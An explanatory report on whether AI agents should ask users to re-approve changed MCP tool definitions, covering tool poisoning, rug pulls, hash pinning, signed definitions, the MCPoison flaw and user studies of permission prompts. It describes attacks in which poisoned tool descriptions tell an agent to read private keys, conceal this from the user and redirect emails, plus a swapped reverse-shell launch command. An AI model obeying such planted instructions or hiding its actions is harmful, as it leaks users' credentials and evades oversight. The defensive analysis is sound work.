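# Re-approving changed tool definitions for AI agents: what the record of key pinning and permission prompts shows

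## How AI agents learn what their tools do, and how that text can change

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by calling tools, such as functions that search a database, send an email or run a command on the user's machine. The model learns what a tool does from a short text called the tool definition, and usually does not see the tool's code. The tool's supplier writes this definition and can change it at any time, even after a user has approved the tool.

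One proposed defence is re-approval. The agent program stores a record of the text the user approved, compares later versions with it, and asks a person to approve any change before the model may use the tool. Computer users have seen similar warnings about changed encryption keys for decades, and much of the evidence on whether re-approval would work for agents comes from how they responded.

Most of the discussion concerns the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits when it released the current version in July 2026. MCP connects a client, which runs the agent, to a server, which supplies the tools and often belongs to a third party. The client fetches the tool definitions from the server and calls the tools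 on the model's behalf.

### What a tool definition contains

In the Model Context Protocol specification (*Tools*, 2026), each tool definition has a name, a description and an input schema, which formally lists the parameters the tool accepts. It can also include a display title, icons, an output schema and annotations about the tool's behaviour. The specification's example, get_weather, has the description "Get current weather information for a location" and one required parameter, location, with the note "City name or zip code".

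A user may see that description as a label on a settings page, but the model uses it more like instructions in a manual. The client copies the definitions into the model's context, the text from which the model produces its next output, and the model uses them to decide whether to call get_weather, when in the task to call it, and with what arguments. Honest suppliers rely on this. The specification recommends that a shopping-cart tool state in its description how long an unused basket lasts, so that the model can take the limit into account before creating one. A description can also legitimately include an instruction such as "call this before any other tool".

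The format does not separate facts about the tool from instructions to the model. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of 38 threats to MCP systems, points out that the protocol does not validate the tool's description, and that the descriptions of individual parameters are equally free-form and visible to the model. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, attributes the weakness to the models, which he says will trust any source of "convincing sounding tokens".

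### From the first listing to the change notice

Suppose a user adds a weather server to an agent. The client connects and sends a `tools/list` request. The server replies with its tool definitions, and the client puts them into the model's context before any tool is called. Earlier versions of MCP required a handshake before the request. The July version dropped it (Model Context Protocol, 2026), although the official TypeScript client still performs it by default (Model Context Protocol, *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28*).

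When the user asks about the weather in New York, the model selects `get_weather`, the client sends a `tools/call` request with that location, and the server returns the temperature. MCP lets each client decide how to ask for the user's approval. Some clients ask once, when the user installs the server. Others ask before each call, and several coding programs let the user turn these prompts off, according to *Jumping the line*, a post from the security firm Trail of Bits.

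Some months later the supplier edits the definition. The server may announce the change, but Model Context Protocol's *Subscriptions* (2026) does not require it to support such notices, and a client receives them only if it has opened a notification stream and requested this type. The notice contains only its own name, `notifications/tools/list_changed`, and an identifier for the stream, with no indication of which tool changed or how. The rule for sending it covers changes to "the list of available tools" and does not mention a tool that keeps its name while its description changes.

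The client has to send `tools/list` again to learn what changed. If it receives no notice of a change, it normally sends the request when it next needs the list after its stored copy has expired. Each list comes with a lifetime, five minutes in the specification's example, but Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) treats this as a hint and allows the server to change its tools sooner. The new definitions replace the old ones unless the client takes further action.

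Many changes are routine, such as when suppliers add features or reword descriptions that models misread. A contributor to *MCP*, a thread on the user forum of the coding editor Cursor, described servers that reveal more tools once the user has logged in or once the server has detected the type of project that is open. The July version limits such changes. A server's list may still change over time and may differ with the caller's credentials, but it must not vary from one connection to the next or as a side effect of other requests. Servers should also return their tools in a consistent order. Both rules make lists easier to compare, since two fetches with the same credentials should match unless the supplier has changed something.

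### What the specification requires of clients

The current version of MCP is 2026-07-28, and the project's roadmap sets a target of 30 March 2027 for the next version (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The pages on tools, caching and subscriptions contain no rule about approving a changed definition, so they do not require a client to compare the new text with the approved text, keep a changed tool away from the model, or ask the user for approval again.

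They do contain more general rules. A human should always be able to refuse a tool call, and clients should ask for confirmation before sensitive operations and show the user a call's inputs before sending them. The Model Context Protocol project's overview, in the draft that became this version, is stricter and requires the application to obtain explicit consent before it invokes any tool. The project acknowledges there that MCP cannot enforce such principles at the protocol level. The overview also does not specify whether a user's consent to get_weather in March covers the text the tool carries in June, if that text has since changed.

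MCP does not require clients to leave out a tool whose definition has been rewritten, but it could, because it already requires this for one kind of formatting error. A definition can mark certain parameters to tell the client to copy their values into the headers of a web request. If the definition breaks the formatting rules for that mark, a client that connects over the web must leave the tool out of its list and should log a warning.

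Several people have proposed ways to close the gap. SEP-1766 proposes amending the standard so that every server publishes a digest, or fingerprint, of each tool. *ADR-004* (2026), a design record from MCP Hangar, a software project that had already built much the same function, describes the proposal as open and unmerged on 1 May 2026. The July list of changes does not mention the proposal. Sharif (2026), in *MCPS*, proposes signing tool definitions as part of an envelope around MCP's messages, which would leave the core protocol unchanged. The official roadmap plans support for ETags, a kind of version label used on the web, but as part of its work on caching. On the web, a server assigns its own ETags, so a dishonest server could change the text and keep the same label.

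### Tool poisoning and the rug pull

Much of the worry about changed definitions goes back to *MCP Security Notification*, which the agent security company Invariant Labs published on 1 April 2025. The company's researchers gave the name "tool poisoning" to attacks that place instructions in a tool definition to steer the model against the user's interest.

Their demonstration used a tool that added two numbers and took a third parameter, sidenote. The tool's description included instructions for the model to read two files on the user's computer and pass their contents in that parameter. One was a configuration file of a kind that often holds credentials for other services, and the other was a private key for logging in to remote machines. The description also included instructions to keep quiet about the files and talk about the mathematics of addition instead. When the researchers ran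 this in Cursor, the agent followed the instructions. Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but the dialog showed a simplified summary in which the key was not visible.

In a second experiment, the researchers connected a trusted email server alongside the malicious one and wrote in the adding tool's description that all emails had to go to a particular address. The agent then used the trusted tool to send the user's emails there, even when the user had named a different recipient. A permission prompt that appears only when the model calls the adding tool would not have appeared, because the agent never called it.

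Both of these descriptions were malicious from the start, so an attentive person who saw the full text could have refused them. Re-approval is aimed at the rug pull, a variant that Invariant Labs described in the same post, in which a tool becomes malicious after the user has approved it. Shen and colleagues describe a scenario in which a calculator tool passes review and becomes malicious six months later, after an attacker has taken over the maintainer's account. In another, a supplier lets a domain name lapse and an attacker buys it, so every client that still connects to the old address gets its definitions from the attacker. Choosing suppliers carefully does little against either attack, because the original supplier may be honest.

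### Pins and trust on first use

Invariant Labs recommended pinning as the remedy for unauthorised changes. A pin is a stored record of what someone approved, which a program compares with later versions. Usually the record is a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the text so that any edit, even of one letter, produces a different string. The hash stops matching if the supplier of get_weather changes "zip code" to "postcode", and it stops matching in the same way if the supplier adds an order to read the user's private keys. A user therefore can't tell from a mismatch how much the change matters. To show the user what changed, a client must also keep the full old text.

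A client that hashed only a tool's main description would miss an instruction hidden in a parameter's description. Shen and colleagues list such hidden instructions as a separate threat. Pinning the definition also doesn't cover the tool's code, which can change on a remote server while the definition stays the same.

A pin needs a starting value, and the easiest way to get one is trust on first use, in which the client accepts whatever it receives at first contact and afterwards checks only that it has not changed. SSH, the standard program for logging in to remote computers, typically stores a server's key on the first connection and raises an alarm if a different key appears later. Trail of Bits recommended the same approach for MCP, with an alert to users or administrators whenever a server adds a tool or changes a description. This approach does not protect against a tool whose first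 definition already contains the attack. The comparison with SSH is also inexact, because a tool definition is at least partly prose that a person can read, while a key is a meaningless string to the person who has to judge it.

### Detecting, holding and asking

Descriptions of re-approval tend to combine three operations, each of which can work while the others fail. Shen and colleagues, for example, recommend in a single item that clients store hashes of approved definitions, alert users when a definition changes, and require re-approval.

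A client can detect a change by comparing a hash of the current tool definitions with a hash of the earlier ones. This takes little compute and is reliable as long as the client fetches the tool list and the hash covers everything the model reads. The client depends on the server's cooperation only if it waits for a notice before fetching the list again, because it would then miss any change the server did not announce.

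A client can detect a changed tool definition without holding the tool back, which means keeping the new text from having any effect until somebody has decided about it. According to the Model Context Protocol documentation, a change notice makes the client in the official Python kit discard its stored tool list. The next fetch then brings in the new definitions, which keeps the agent up to date, but discarding the old list does not hold the new definitions for a decision.

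A hold has to cover the tool's description as well as calls to the tool. Trail of Bits tested a description with an instruction to put a certain prefix before every shell command, supposedly because the user's operating system required it. The prefix would have let anyone on the machine read and alter the user's home folder. The description took effect as soon as the client had connected and copied it into the model's context, whether or not the model ever called the tool. So if a client asks for approval when a changed description is already in the context, the description can affect the model before the user answers.

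Even if the prompt appears on time and the tool is on hold, asking the user may achieve nothing, because the user may approve without reading or be unable to tell whether the text is dangerous. There are other ways to end a hold. The client could continue with the old text, or an administrator could decide for a whole company. Existing systems still rely heavily on the user. In *Systematization of Knowledge*, a survey of MCP security, Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues (2025) describe human approval of tool calls as the main and often the only line of defence.

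People who agree that clients should detect changed tool definitions disagree about what to do next. Some want the client to ask the user again at every change, because the user approved only the earlier text. Sceptics expect users who see these prompts regularly to click through them, so the prompts would add delay but little safety. Others would have the agent keep using a stored copy of the approved definitions and leave decisions about updates to someone or something other than the user.

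## The case for asking a person again at every change

The argument for re-approval starts from the premise that users consent only to the text they saw. Christian Schneider's *Why MCP security is different* describes a server that supplies facts, then starts returning a new description with instructions for the model to read the user's private login key and attach it to its next web request. Schneider writes that the user's consent rested on "a description that no longer exists".

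Consenting to a supplier, rather than to a particular wording, works less well for tool definitions than for most software, because a new description can also change how the model uses other suppliers' tools. Someone who installs a weather app expects it to change and doesn't reread anything when it does. But in Invariant Labs' experiment with the redirected emails, the user had approved a tool for adding numbers, which can hardly count as agreeing to a new rule about email.

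Users have no dependable way to learn that a tool definition has changed unless the client compares the new text with the old. A scan at installation covers only the first version, and a dishonest supplier who assigns the version numbers can change the text without changing the number.

If a client asks only about suspicious changes, an attacker who knows which edits it lets through can use one of those. In *SchemaCaps*, accepted for a conference in February 2027, Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2027) propose a rule that asks only when a new input schema could widen what the agent may do. They concede that a server could change its behaviour and disguise this as a rewording, which their rule would accept silently and a pin on the whole definition would not. They call pinning "simpler and sound".

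They also staged attacks on a server that sends reports and deploys software, using a script that obeyed any injected instruction in place of the agent. In four attacks the server widened its schema, for instance so that a report could go to an outside address. A client that accepted all changes let these attacks through. A client that pinned the definitions blocked them, though it also asked about a harmless new field for a report's priority. When the server changed its behaviour without changing its schema, the attack succeeded under pinning and every other rule they tried. They counted an attack as blocked if the client asked about the change and refused the call, so the result shows that the hold works but not how a person would have answered.

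Holding a changed tool until someone approves it is the part of the argument that depends least on people, since an attacker gains nothing if nobody answers the prompt. The user can't use the tool in the meantime. If an attacker has taken over the whole server, tools whose definitions haven't changed stay in use, possibly with altered code behind them.

Finally, defenders of re-approval can argue that it helps even if many users approve changes without reading them. A server could serve a malicious description for an hour and then restore the old one, and a client that kept no record would have nothing to examine. If the client keeps each approved version, an investigator can recover the text later. The attacker also has to show that text to every target, and a single careful reader could expose it to everyone else.

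This last claim is weaker than the others because it rests on reasoning, not measurement. How often anyone reads carefully is a question for experiments on approval prompts. The record also has limits, as Ameur and colleagues note. Their program keeps a signed log of its decisions, but a log on one machine cannot reveal a server that gives different clients different definitions. If an attacker sends the malicious version only to selected users, a careful reader may never see it.

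### How mcp-context-protector holds a changed tool

The most complete working version of this idea is mcp-context-protector, a wrapper announced in Trail of Bits' *We built the security layer MCP always needed* (2025). The agent program starts the wrapper as if it were an ordinary MCP server, the wrapper connects to the real server, and every message between the two passes through it. Neither the agent program nor the server needs to be modified.

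When the wrapper first connects to a server, it blocks everything, including the tool descriptions. The user has to open a terminal and run a review command, which prints the server's general instructions for the model and the descriptions of its tools and their parameters. If the user approves, the wrapper saves this configuration in a file on the user's machine. Trail of Bits calls this trust on first use, but it is stricter than usual because a person has to review the first version too.

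According to the documentation for Trail of Bits' *mcp-context-protector*, the wrapper compares the server's current configuration with the saved ones at every new connection and whenever the server announces a change to its tools. It compares the general instructions, tool descriptions and input schemas. It does not prompt the user again if only the order of tools or parameters has changed, or if the server returns to any configuration the user has already approved.

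If the supplier now rewrites the description of get_weather, the wrapper leaves that tool out of the list it passes on, so the new text never enters the model's context. The server's other approved tools continue to work. The wrapper also leaves out any newly added tool. If the supplier changes the server's general instructions, which belong to no single tool, the wrapper blocks the whole server.

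The user then runs the review command again. In a terminal, invisible control codes can conceal words or clear the screen, so during a review the wrapper replaces each code's first character with the letters ESC, which makes the code harmless and visible. The user can also have a separate detection program, such as Meta's LlamaFirewall, check the text. The documentation describes printing the server's configuration but does not mention highlighting the changed words, which would matter to someone reviewing a server with forty tools.

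To use the changed tool, a user has to leave the agent program, run the command, approve, and restart the program, instead of answering a dialog box in the middle of a task. Approving without thinking therefore takes more work than clicking a button, and a user who does nothing is left with a blocked tool rather than a dangerous one.

Trail of Bits, which built the wrapper, concedes that manual review is a weak point. If a server gives access to a large and complex service, its vendor may change the tool definitions every time the service changes. Over time, users who have to review these changes may miss signs of malice or stop using such controls altogether. For servers that change often, the company suggests that organisations have security engineers review the changes centrally instead of asking each user every time.

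*We built the security layer MCP always needed* (mbgsec, 2025), a comment with the same title as the announcement, raises a different worry. It objects that developers would have to set up their servers through the wrapper instead of the program they already use, and so could not benefit from the built-in MCP server stores that makers of agent programs were creating. It also calls chaining several such gateways impractical, and expects developers to choose a general gateway with some security features over one that offers only security. The wrapper can find and edit the configuration files of six common clients, including Claude Desktop, Cursor and Visual Studio Code, which partly answers the first objection. But users still have to know that the wrapper exists and decide to install it, and those most at risk from a rug pull probably won't.

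### Signed versions and renewed consent in ETDI

*ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) proposes building re-approval into the protocol. Under its Enhanced Tool Definition Interface, a supplier signs each tool definition with a private key, and the client checks the signature with the matching public key. The signed definition contains a version number and a list of the permissions the tool needs, along with the usual name, description and schema. Any change requires a new version with a new signature.

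The paper sets out the client's procedure in pseudo-code. The client first verifies the signature and rejects the tool outright if it is invalid. It then looks for an earlier approval of the same tool:

- If there is none, the client asks the user to approve the new tool.
- If the version number is higher than the approved one, the client asks the user to approve the new version.
- If the number is the same, the client hashes the content and compares the result with the stored hash. When they differ, it logs "tampering" and asks the user whether to re-approve.
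- If the number is lower, the client logs a warning, and a policy that the paper leaves open determines whether to allow the tool.

After a yes, the client stores the version, the hash and the permissions.

The signature reduces the number of cases in which the user has to be asked. If a supplier lets a domain name lapse and a stranger buys it, the stranger controls the address but not the supplier's key. An ETDI client would reject the stranger's new definitions without asking the user, while a client that only pins definitions would ask. The signature doesn't protect against a supplier who turns malicious, or an attacker who has stolen the key along with the maintainer's account. In those cases, protection again depends on the user's answer.

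The design requires suppliers to change the version number whenever they change a definition, so altered content under an old number is either an error or an attack. Oddly, the client asks the user to approve such content when it could simply refuse it. The paper is also inconsistent about what counts as a change. Its statement of principles covers any edit to the definition, but its later security analysis mentions only "security-relevant aspects", with permissions and the schema as examples. A client built on the narrower wording could accept a poisoned description without asking the user again.

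Bhatt and colleagues illustrate the rug pull with a tool called Daily Wallpaper, which has permission to use the internet and change the desktop picture. Weeks after the user approves it, the supplier alters the code on the server so that the tool also searches the user's documents for financial terms and uploads what it finds. The tool is still labelled version 1.0, and a comparison of definitions would find no difference. Bhatt and colleagues propose adding to the definition a hash of the tool's API contract, a formal description of the requests it accepts and the replies it gives. This would expose a change to the interface, but a tool can start reading documents without accepting any new kind of request, which would leave the hash unchanged.

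ETDI also requires more work from other people than a wrapper does. Suppliers have to manage keys and clients have to implement the checks, and neither gains much until the other has done its part. Bhatt and colleagues list this as an obstacle, along with the difficulty of designing a re-approval process that people can use. They cite research on Android permissions as a guide to that design, but they argue for ETDI on security grounds and report no trial with users.

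### The MCPoison flaw in Cursor

In July 2025 researchers at the security company Check Point found that Cursor prompted users once, and never again, to approve the configuration that specifies how to launch a server. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), in *CVE-2025-54136*, called the flaw MCPoison. It did not involve tool descriptions.

A software project can contain a file that lists MCP servers for Cursor to run. Each entry has a name, a command to run on the user's machine, and its arguments. When a user opened a project with an unfamiliar entry, Cursor asked for approval. It recorded the approval under the entry's name and did not check later whether the command or its arguments had changed.

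An attacker who could write to a project's shared repository, where the team keeps its code, could exploit this by first adding an entry with a harmless command, such as `echo`, which only prints text. A colleague opens the project, sees the prompt and approves the entry. Later the attacker keeps the entry's name but replaces the command with one that opens a reverse shell, a connection through which the attacker can run commands on the colleague's computer. The new command runs without a prompt the next time the colleague synchronises the project or reopens Cursor, and again every time the project opens. Developers' machines often hold source code and cloud credentials, so the consequences could extend well beyond one computer.

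The researchers reported the flaw on 16 July, and Cursor released version 1.3 on 29 July. The release notes did not mention the vulnerability, but Charikov and colleagues tested the new version and found that any change to the configuration, even one added space, triggered a prompt. The user had to approve or reject the changed entry before it could take effect.

This is close to an ideal case for defenders of re-approval, because the approved text no longer existed and a simple comparison would have caught the swap. The company's fix, which took thirteen days, detects the change, holds the entry back and asks for approval again. It does this even if only a space has changed. A space in a command can split one file path into two, so a rule that ignored spaces would have to know which ones matter. Trail of Bits made the same choice in its wrapper, which treats a server as entirely new if its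 launch command has changed at all, although it ignores the order of the tools.

The case does not carry over fully to tool definitions. A launch command is usually short, so a developer has a fair chance of noticing when `echo` is replaced by a reverse shell. Launch commands also probably change less often than descriptions do. The fix applies to the configuration file on the user's side, so we can't infer from it what Cursor does when a server launched with the same command returns a rewritten description.

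### What clients did in September 2026

Ameur and colleagues surveyed eight products on 30 September 2026 to find out what happens when an approved tool's input schema widens. They built a test server with a tool called `read_file`. During a session, the server dropped a restriction on which files the tool could read and added a `webhookUrl` parameter for a web address. It kept the tool's name and description and announced the change. The researchers then had each client they ran fetch the new tool list and call the tool with a value that only the new schema allowed.

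| Product | Evidence | Response to a widened schema |
|---|---|---|
| MCP TypeScript SDK | Test and source code | Gives the new list only to code that a developer has added for the purpose; sends the widened call |
| MCP Python SDK | Test and source code | Gives the notice only to code that a developer has added; sends the widened call |
| Vercel AI SDK | Test and source code | Accepts the change silently by default; an optional check reports it |
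| VS Code, agent mode | Source code | Keeps existing approvals, because it identifies the tool by name |
| Claude Code | Documentation | Refreshes the list; permission rules match tool names |
| Claude Desktop | Documentation | Not determinable |
| Cursor | Documentation | Not determinable |
| mcp-scan | Test and source code | Gives no warning, because it hashes only the description |

None of the six products whose behaviour the researchers could determine asked for approval again. Three of the six are software kits from which developers build clients, and a developer could add the missing check. A fourth, mcp-scan, is a scanner and could not have blocked a tool. Only the other two, VS Code and Claude Code, are programs in which ordinary users approve tools and then run them. The researchers read VS Code's source code and Claude Code's documentation but ran neither program, and they warn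 that a product may behave differently from its documentation.

With those limits, the survey points to the same weakness that Check Point found in Cursor's launch files. VS Code and Claude Code both tie a user's permission to the tool's name, and Cursor's documentation describes an allowlist that also works by name. Such a permission would presumably still apply after a tool's description was rewritten, just as it does after its schema is widened, although the test did not include a changed description. Schneider cites a similar 2025 finding by Elastic Security Labs that most MCP clients did not ask again when a description changed.

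The `detectToolDrift` check in Vercel's kit comes closest to what defenders of re-approval want, because it flags any change to a definition. But a developer has to switch it on, and the survey describes it only as reporting that the tool has changed, so the developer would still have to decide whether to hold the tool for approval and whom to ask.

### The scanner that stopped pinning

MCP-Scan, one of the first products to offer pinning for MCP, no longer offers it. Invariant Labs released the free scanner ten days after its post on tool poisoning and described it in *Introducing MCP-Scan* (2025). The scanner connected to the servers in a user's configuration files, looked for malicious instructions in their tool descriptions, and stored hashes of the tools so that a later scan could detect a rug pull.

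The scanner detected changes but did not block a changed tool until someone approved it. In its basic mode it worked only when somebody ran it, so an agent could use a changed description for weeks before the next scan, and the scan would miss the change if the server had already restored the old text. A changed description produced the warning "Entity has changed", which Invariant Labs' *Issue Code Reference* describes as a possible rug pull. The reference lists it among potential threats to keep an eye on, ranked below identified threats that users should deal with as soon as possible. Ameur and colleagues found that the hash covered only the description, so the scanner missed the new `webhookUrl` parameter on their test server.

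The security company Snyk now publishes the scanner as Agent Scan. On its page for an early release under that name, Snyk still listed detecting rug pulls "via hashing" among the main features. According to Ameur and colleagues, Snyk kept pinning through version 0.4.5 and removed it in version 0.4.6. Snyk gives no reason on its package page for version 0.4.6 or on its later project page, so the removal is not evidence that users ignored the warnings or that pinning had failed.

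## The case that people will approve without reading

Sceptics of re-approval mostly doubt that users will read a changed tool definition before lifting the hold on the tool. If a user approves every change unread, a poisoned description still reaches the model after a delay, and the client has a record that the user agreed to it.

Their argument rests on four premises:

- Approval prompts come often.
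- Nearly all of them concern something harmless.
- Reading one properly takes time that the user would rather spend on the task.
- People who keep reading and finding nothing wrong pay less and less attention.

If all four premises hold, users probably won't be looking closely when the rare malicious change arrives. The first two depend on which tools someone uses, since a user with three stable servers may go weeks without a changed definition. The other two are claims about people, and several research groups gathered evidence on them in 2026.

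### Habituation and rational disregard

People can stop reading prompts for two reasons. One is habituation, in which attention to a signal weakens as it repeats without consequence. This can happen even to someone who intends to read. The other is a judgement, not always conscious, that reading isn't worth the effort.

The second explanation comes from Herley, a Microsoft researcher, who argued in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009) that users who ignore security advice are behaving rationally. Suppose an attack hits 1% of users a year and takes each victim ten hours to clean up. Averaged over all users, that is six minutes a year, or 0.98 seconds a day. A daily precaution that takes longer than this uses more time than it saves, even if it works perfectly.

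Herley proposed that advice is worth following only if the effort it takes is less than Δp × H, where Δp is the reduction in a user's yearly chance of becoming a victim and H is the harm a victim suffers. Security experts tend to talk about H, the worst case, but users respond to the average harm, which is a thousand times smaller if one user in a thousand falls victim each year. Herley's extreme case was the browser's certificate error, which had never saved anyone from harm, as far as Herley could tell.

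An experiment with agent prompts gives rough numbers for the same calculation. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had 80 volunteers approve or deny an agent's proposed actions, half of which were malicious. Volunteers who saw a conventional prompt took a median of 16.3 seconds and approved 55% of the malicious actions. Those who saw a fuller display, with the user's original instructions and the combined effect of the agent's steps, took a median of 33.2 seconds and approved 24.2%. The second group therefore spent about 17 more seconds per prompt and approved about 31 fewer of every 100 malicious actions.

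If a successful attack takes 40 hours to clean up, those seconds save more time than they take when more than about one prompt in 2,600 is an attack. If cleanup takes four hours, the threshold is one in 260. The real thresholds are probably higher, because people who see an attack in every second prompt look more carefully than people who almost never see one.

Who bears the loss also matters. Herley pointed out that banks usually reimbursed victims of online fraud, which gave users even less reason to be careful. Similarly, a developer who approves a malicious tool may lose the employer's credentials but only a little of their own time. Skipping the text can then make sense for the developer but not for the company.

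If habituation is why people approve without reading, they should catch most attacks at first and fewer after many prompts. If they have instead decided that reading isn't worth the effort, they may miss attacks from the first prompt. Showing fewer prompts should help with habituation, but it does less for people who think reading is pointless, unless the remaining prompts are quicker to judge or more often concern a real attack.

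### Anthropic's experiment with a swapped command

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest experiment on agent prompts. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, traditionally asked the user before running a command or changing a file. In auto mode, a classifier model checks the agent's actions instead and blocks those it classifies as dangerous.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved.

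The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It stopped 800 that a tester had approved and would have allowed six that testers refused. Another 110 got past both.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands shown early in a session and about 5% of those shown after 50 or more prompts. This looks like habituation, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people. Those who got through 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start.

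About five testers in six approved a clearly dangerous command early in the session, before they had seen many prompts, so repetition within the session can explain only a small part of the failure. The testers may have brought the habit of approving without reading from earlier work, or they may have seen no reason to read the prompts.

The participants had little reason to read the prompts. They were not working on their own code and would have lost nothing if the test environment were ruined, so a developer guarding a real project would probably refuse more often. Anthropic was also justifying its own product. It set out to test whether auto mode was at least as safe as an average user clicking through prompts, and it announced the results together with its decision to make auto mode the default for most subscribers.

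Catch rates alone can also mislead, because a reviewer who refuses everything catches every attack. Anthropic didn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier refused in this experiment. In an earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, it reported that the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic employees' agents and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic concedes there that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every action carefully, and the August announcement still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. The experiment therefore supports a claim about how typical people treat prompts, but it doesn't show that a careful reader would fail.

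### What developers do with everyday prompts

Anthropic also reported in August that users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, up from 93% in the earlier post. Anthropic took this as a sign that many users click by reflex. The rate alone isn't enough to conclude that, because attentive users would also approve nearly every prompt if nearly all the requests were harmless.

The settings users choose are better evidence. About half of the people who ran Claude Code from the command line in June 2026 had written a rule that approved some shell commands in advance, and many of these rules were broad enough to let almost any command through. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. These users had decided they didn't want prompts, rather than failing to notice them.

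*When Neither Side Confirms* (2026), a survey of how MCP software handles destructive actions, covered 41 open-source programs and software kits that call tools. By default, 32 of them had no approval step.

Developers' own accounts are more mixed. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. Respondents could choose more than one answer.

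A third of the respondents said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after noticing that the requests were all similar, which is nearly textbook habituation. Another complained that clicking every ten seconds defeated the purpose of using an agent to work faster. That complaint is closer to Herley's argument.

About three-quarters of respondents (76.6%) said they look more closely when an agent wants to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected. Respondents probably overstate how careful they are, and Salerno and colleagues did not watch anyone answer a prompt. Still, if developers do sort requests by apparent risk, the 97% approval rate could reflect quick approval of routine requests and some attention to alarming ones. But Anthropic's testers approved clearly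 dangerous commands in large numbers, which suggests that this sorting works less well than people think.

Even an attentive reader would miss the danger in some prompts. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of coding agents that damaged or leaked files, or could have done so. They judged that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information, for instance by showing a routine-looking command that ran a script whose contents the user couldn't see. The reports show that approval can fail for reasons other than inattention, but they can't show how often prompts fail, because people rarely write about the prompts that worked.

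### Reviewers of agent-written code

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed the same code reviewers over a longer period, about seven months of 2025. It examined 11,429 reviews of agent-written pull requests, which are changes that contributors propose to a project on the hosting site GitHub. A reviewer can approve a pull request, send it back or only comment on it. The study covered 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests.

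The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier halves of reviewers' records to 36.8% in the later halves. Across ten groups of reviews ordered by the reviewer's experience, approvals rose from 27.9% in the first group to 42.4% in the last, while the average number of comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Just over half of the reviewers became more approving, and 28% became less so.

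Yu and colleagues considered three explanations. Reviewers may have learned, correctly, that the agents' code deserved more trust, had too much to review and let more through, or become habituated. The researchers ruled out some simpler causes. The pull requests did not get smaller, and reviewers did not become more lenient in general, since approval of human-written code in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June.

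Yu and colleagues lean towards habituation because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also cut back most on comments. They reason that reviewers who had merely gained trust would have approved more but kept inspecting as closely. But a comment usually records a problem the reviewer found, so cleaner code produces fewer comments and more approvals even when the reviewer reads every line. All four main agents in the study received updates during 2025, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of whether the code improved.

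The median time from a pull request's opening to its review also rose, from 3.9 hours to 13.5. The researchers interpret this as a longer wait in the queue, which fits both the second and third explanations. Even the most experienced group approved fewer than half of the pull requests outright, far below the 97% approval rate for permission prompts. Reviewing code is a recognised job with a visible result, and reviewers often have to deal with the consequences of what they approve.

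### Prompts that people do refuse

In other experiments, people refused far more of the bad requests than Anthropic's testers did. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant for a day of emails, travel and purchases. The assistant took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group of 34 had to approve or deny every action.

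| Study | Reviewers | Bad requests shown to each | Share refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One per session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
| Yan, prompt for every action | 34 people outside the software industry | 7 of 18 | 59.7% |

Yan's participants were clearly reading. They approved 94% of the actions that the task required, and their answers on the seven actions it didn't require depended on what the action was. Thirty of the 34 participants allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, but only seven allowed a public post saying that the user was travelling. People who clicked without looking would have approved both about equally often.

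The table fits the sceptics' second premise, since refusals were rarest where bad requests were rarest, but it can't establish the link because the studies differ in many other ways. For example, Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including the recipient or the amount of money, and the session took about 11 minutes. Hossain and colleagues warn that their even split of good and bad requests is unrealistic and that habituation becomes the main danger when attacks are rare. They recommend varying the share of attacks in future experiments, which would test the premise directly.

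### From commands to changed definitions

No published study appears to have shown people a changed tool definition and recorded whether they approved it. Two come fairly close. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) tested consent prompts for MCP tools on 16 people, but the prompts were about how far a permission should extend, for example to one folder or to several, and the study excluded malicious servers. Ameur and colleagues counted how many re-approvals different pinning rules would require, but did not measure how well people would answer them. The prediction that users will click through definition changes is therefore inferred from evidence on prompts about single commands and on code review.

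People may do better with changed definitions. Prompts about them should normally appear less often than prompts about commands, so they might be among the unexpected requests that developers say they check. Some poisoned descriptions are also blatant. Anyone who reads that a tool for adding numbers needs the user's private key has a good chance of noticing that something is wrong.

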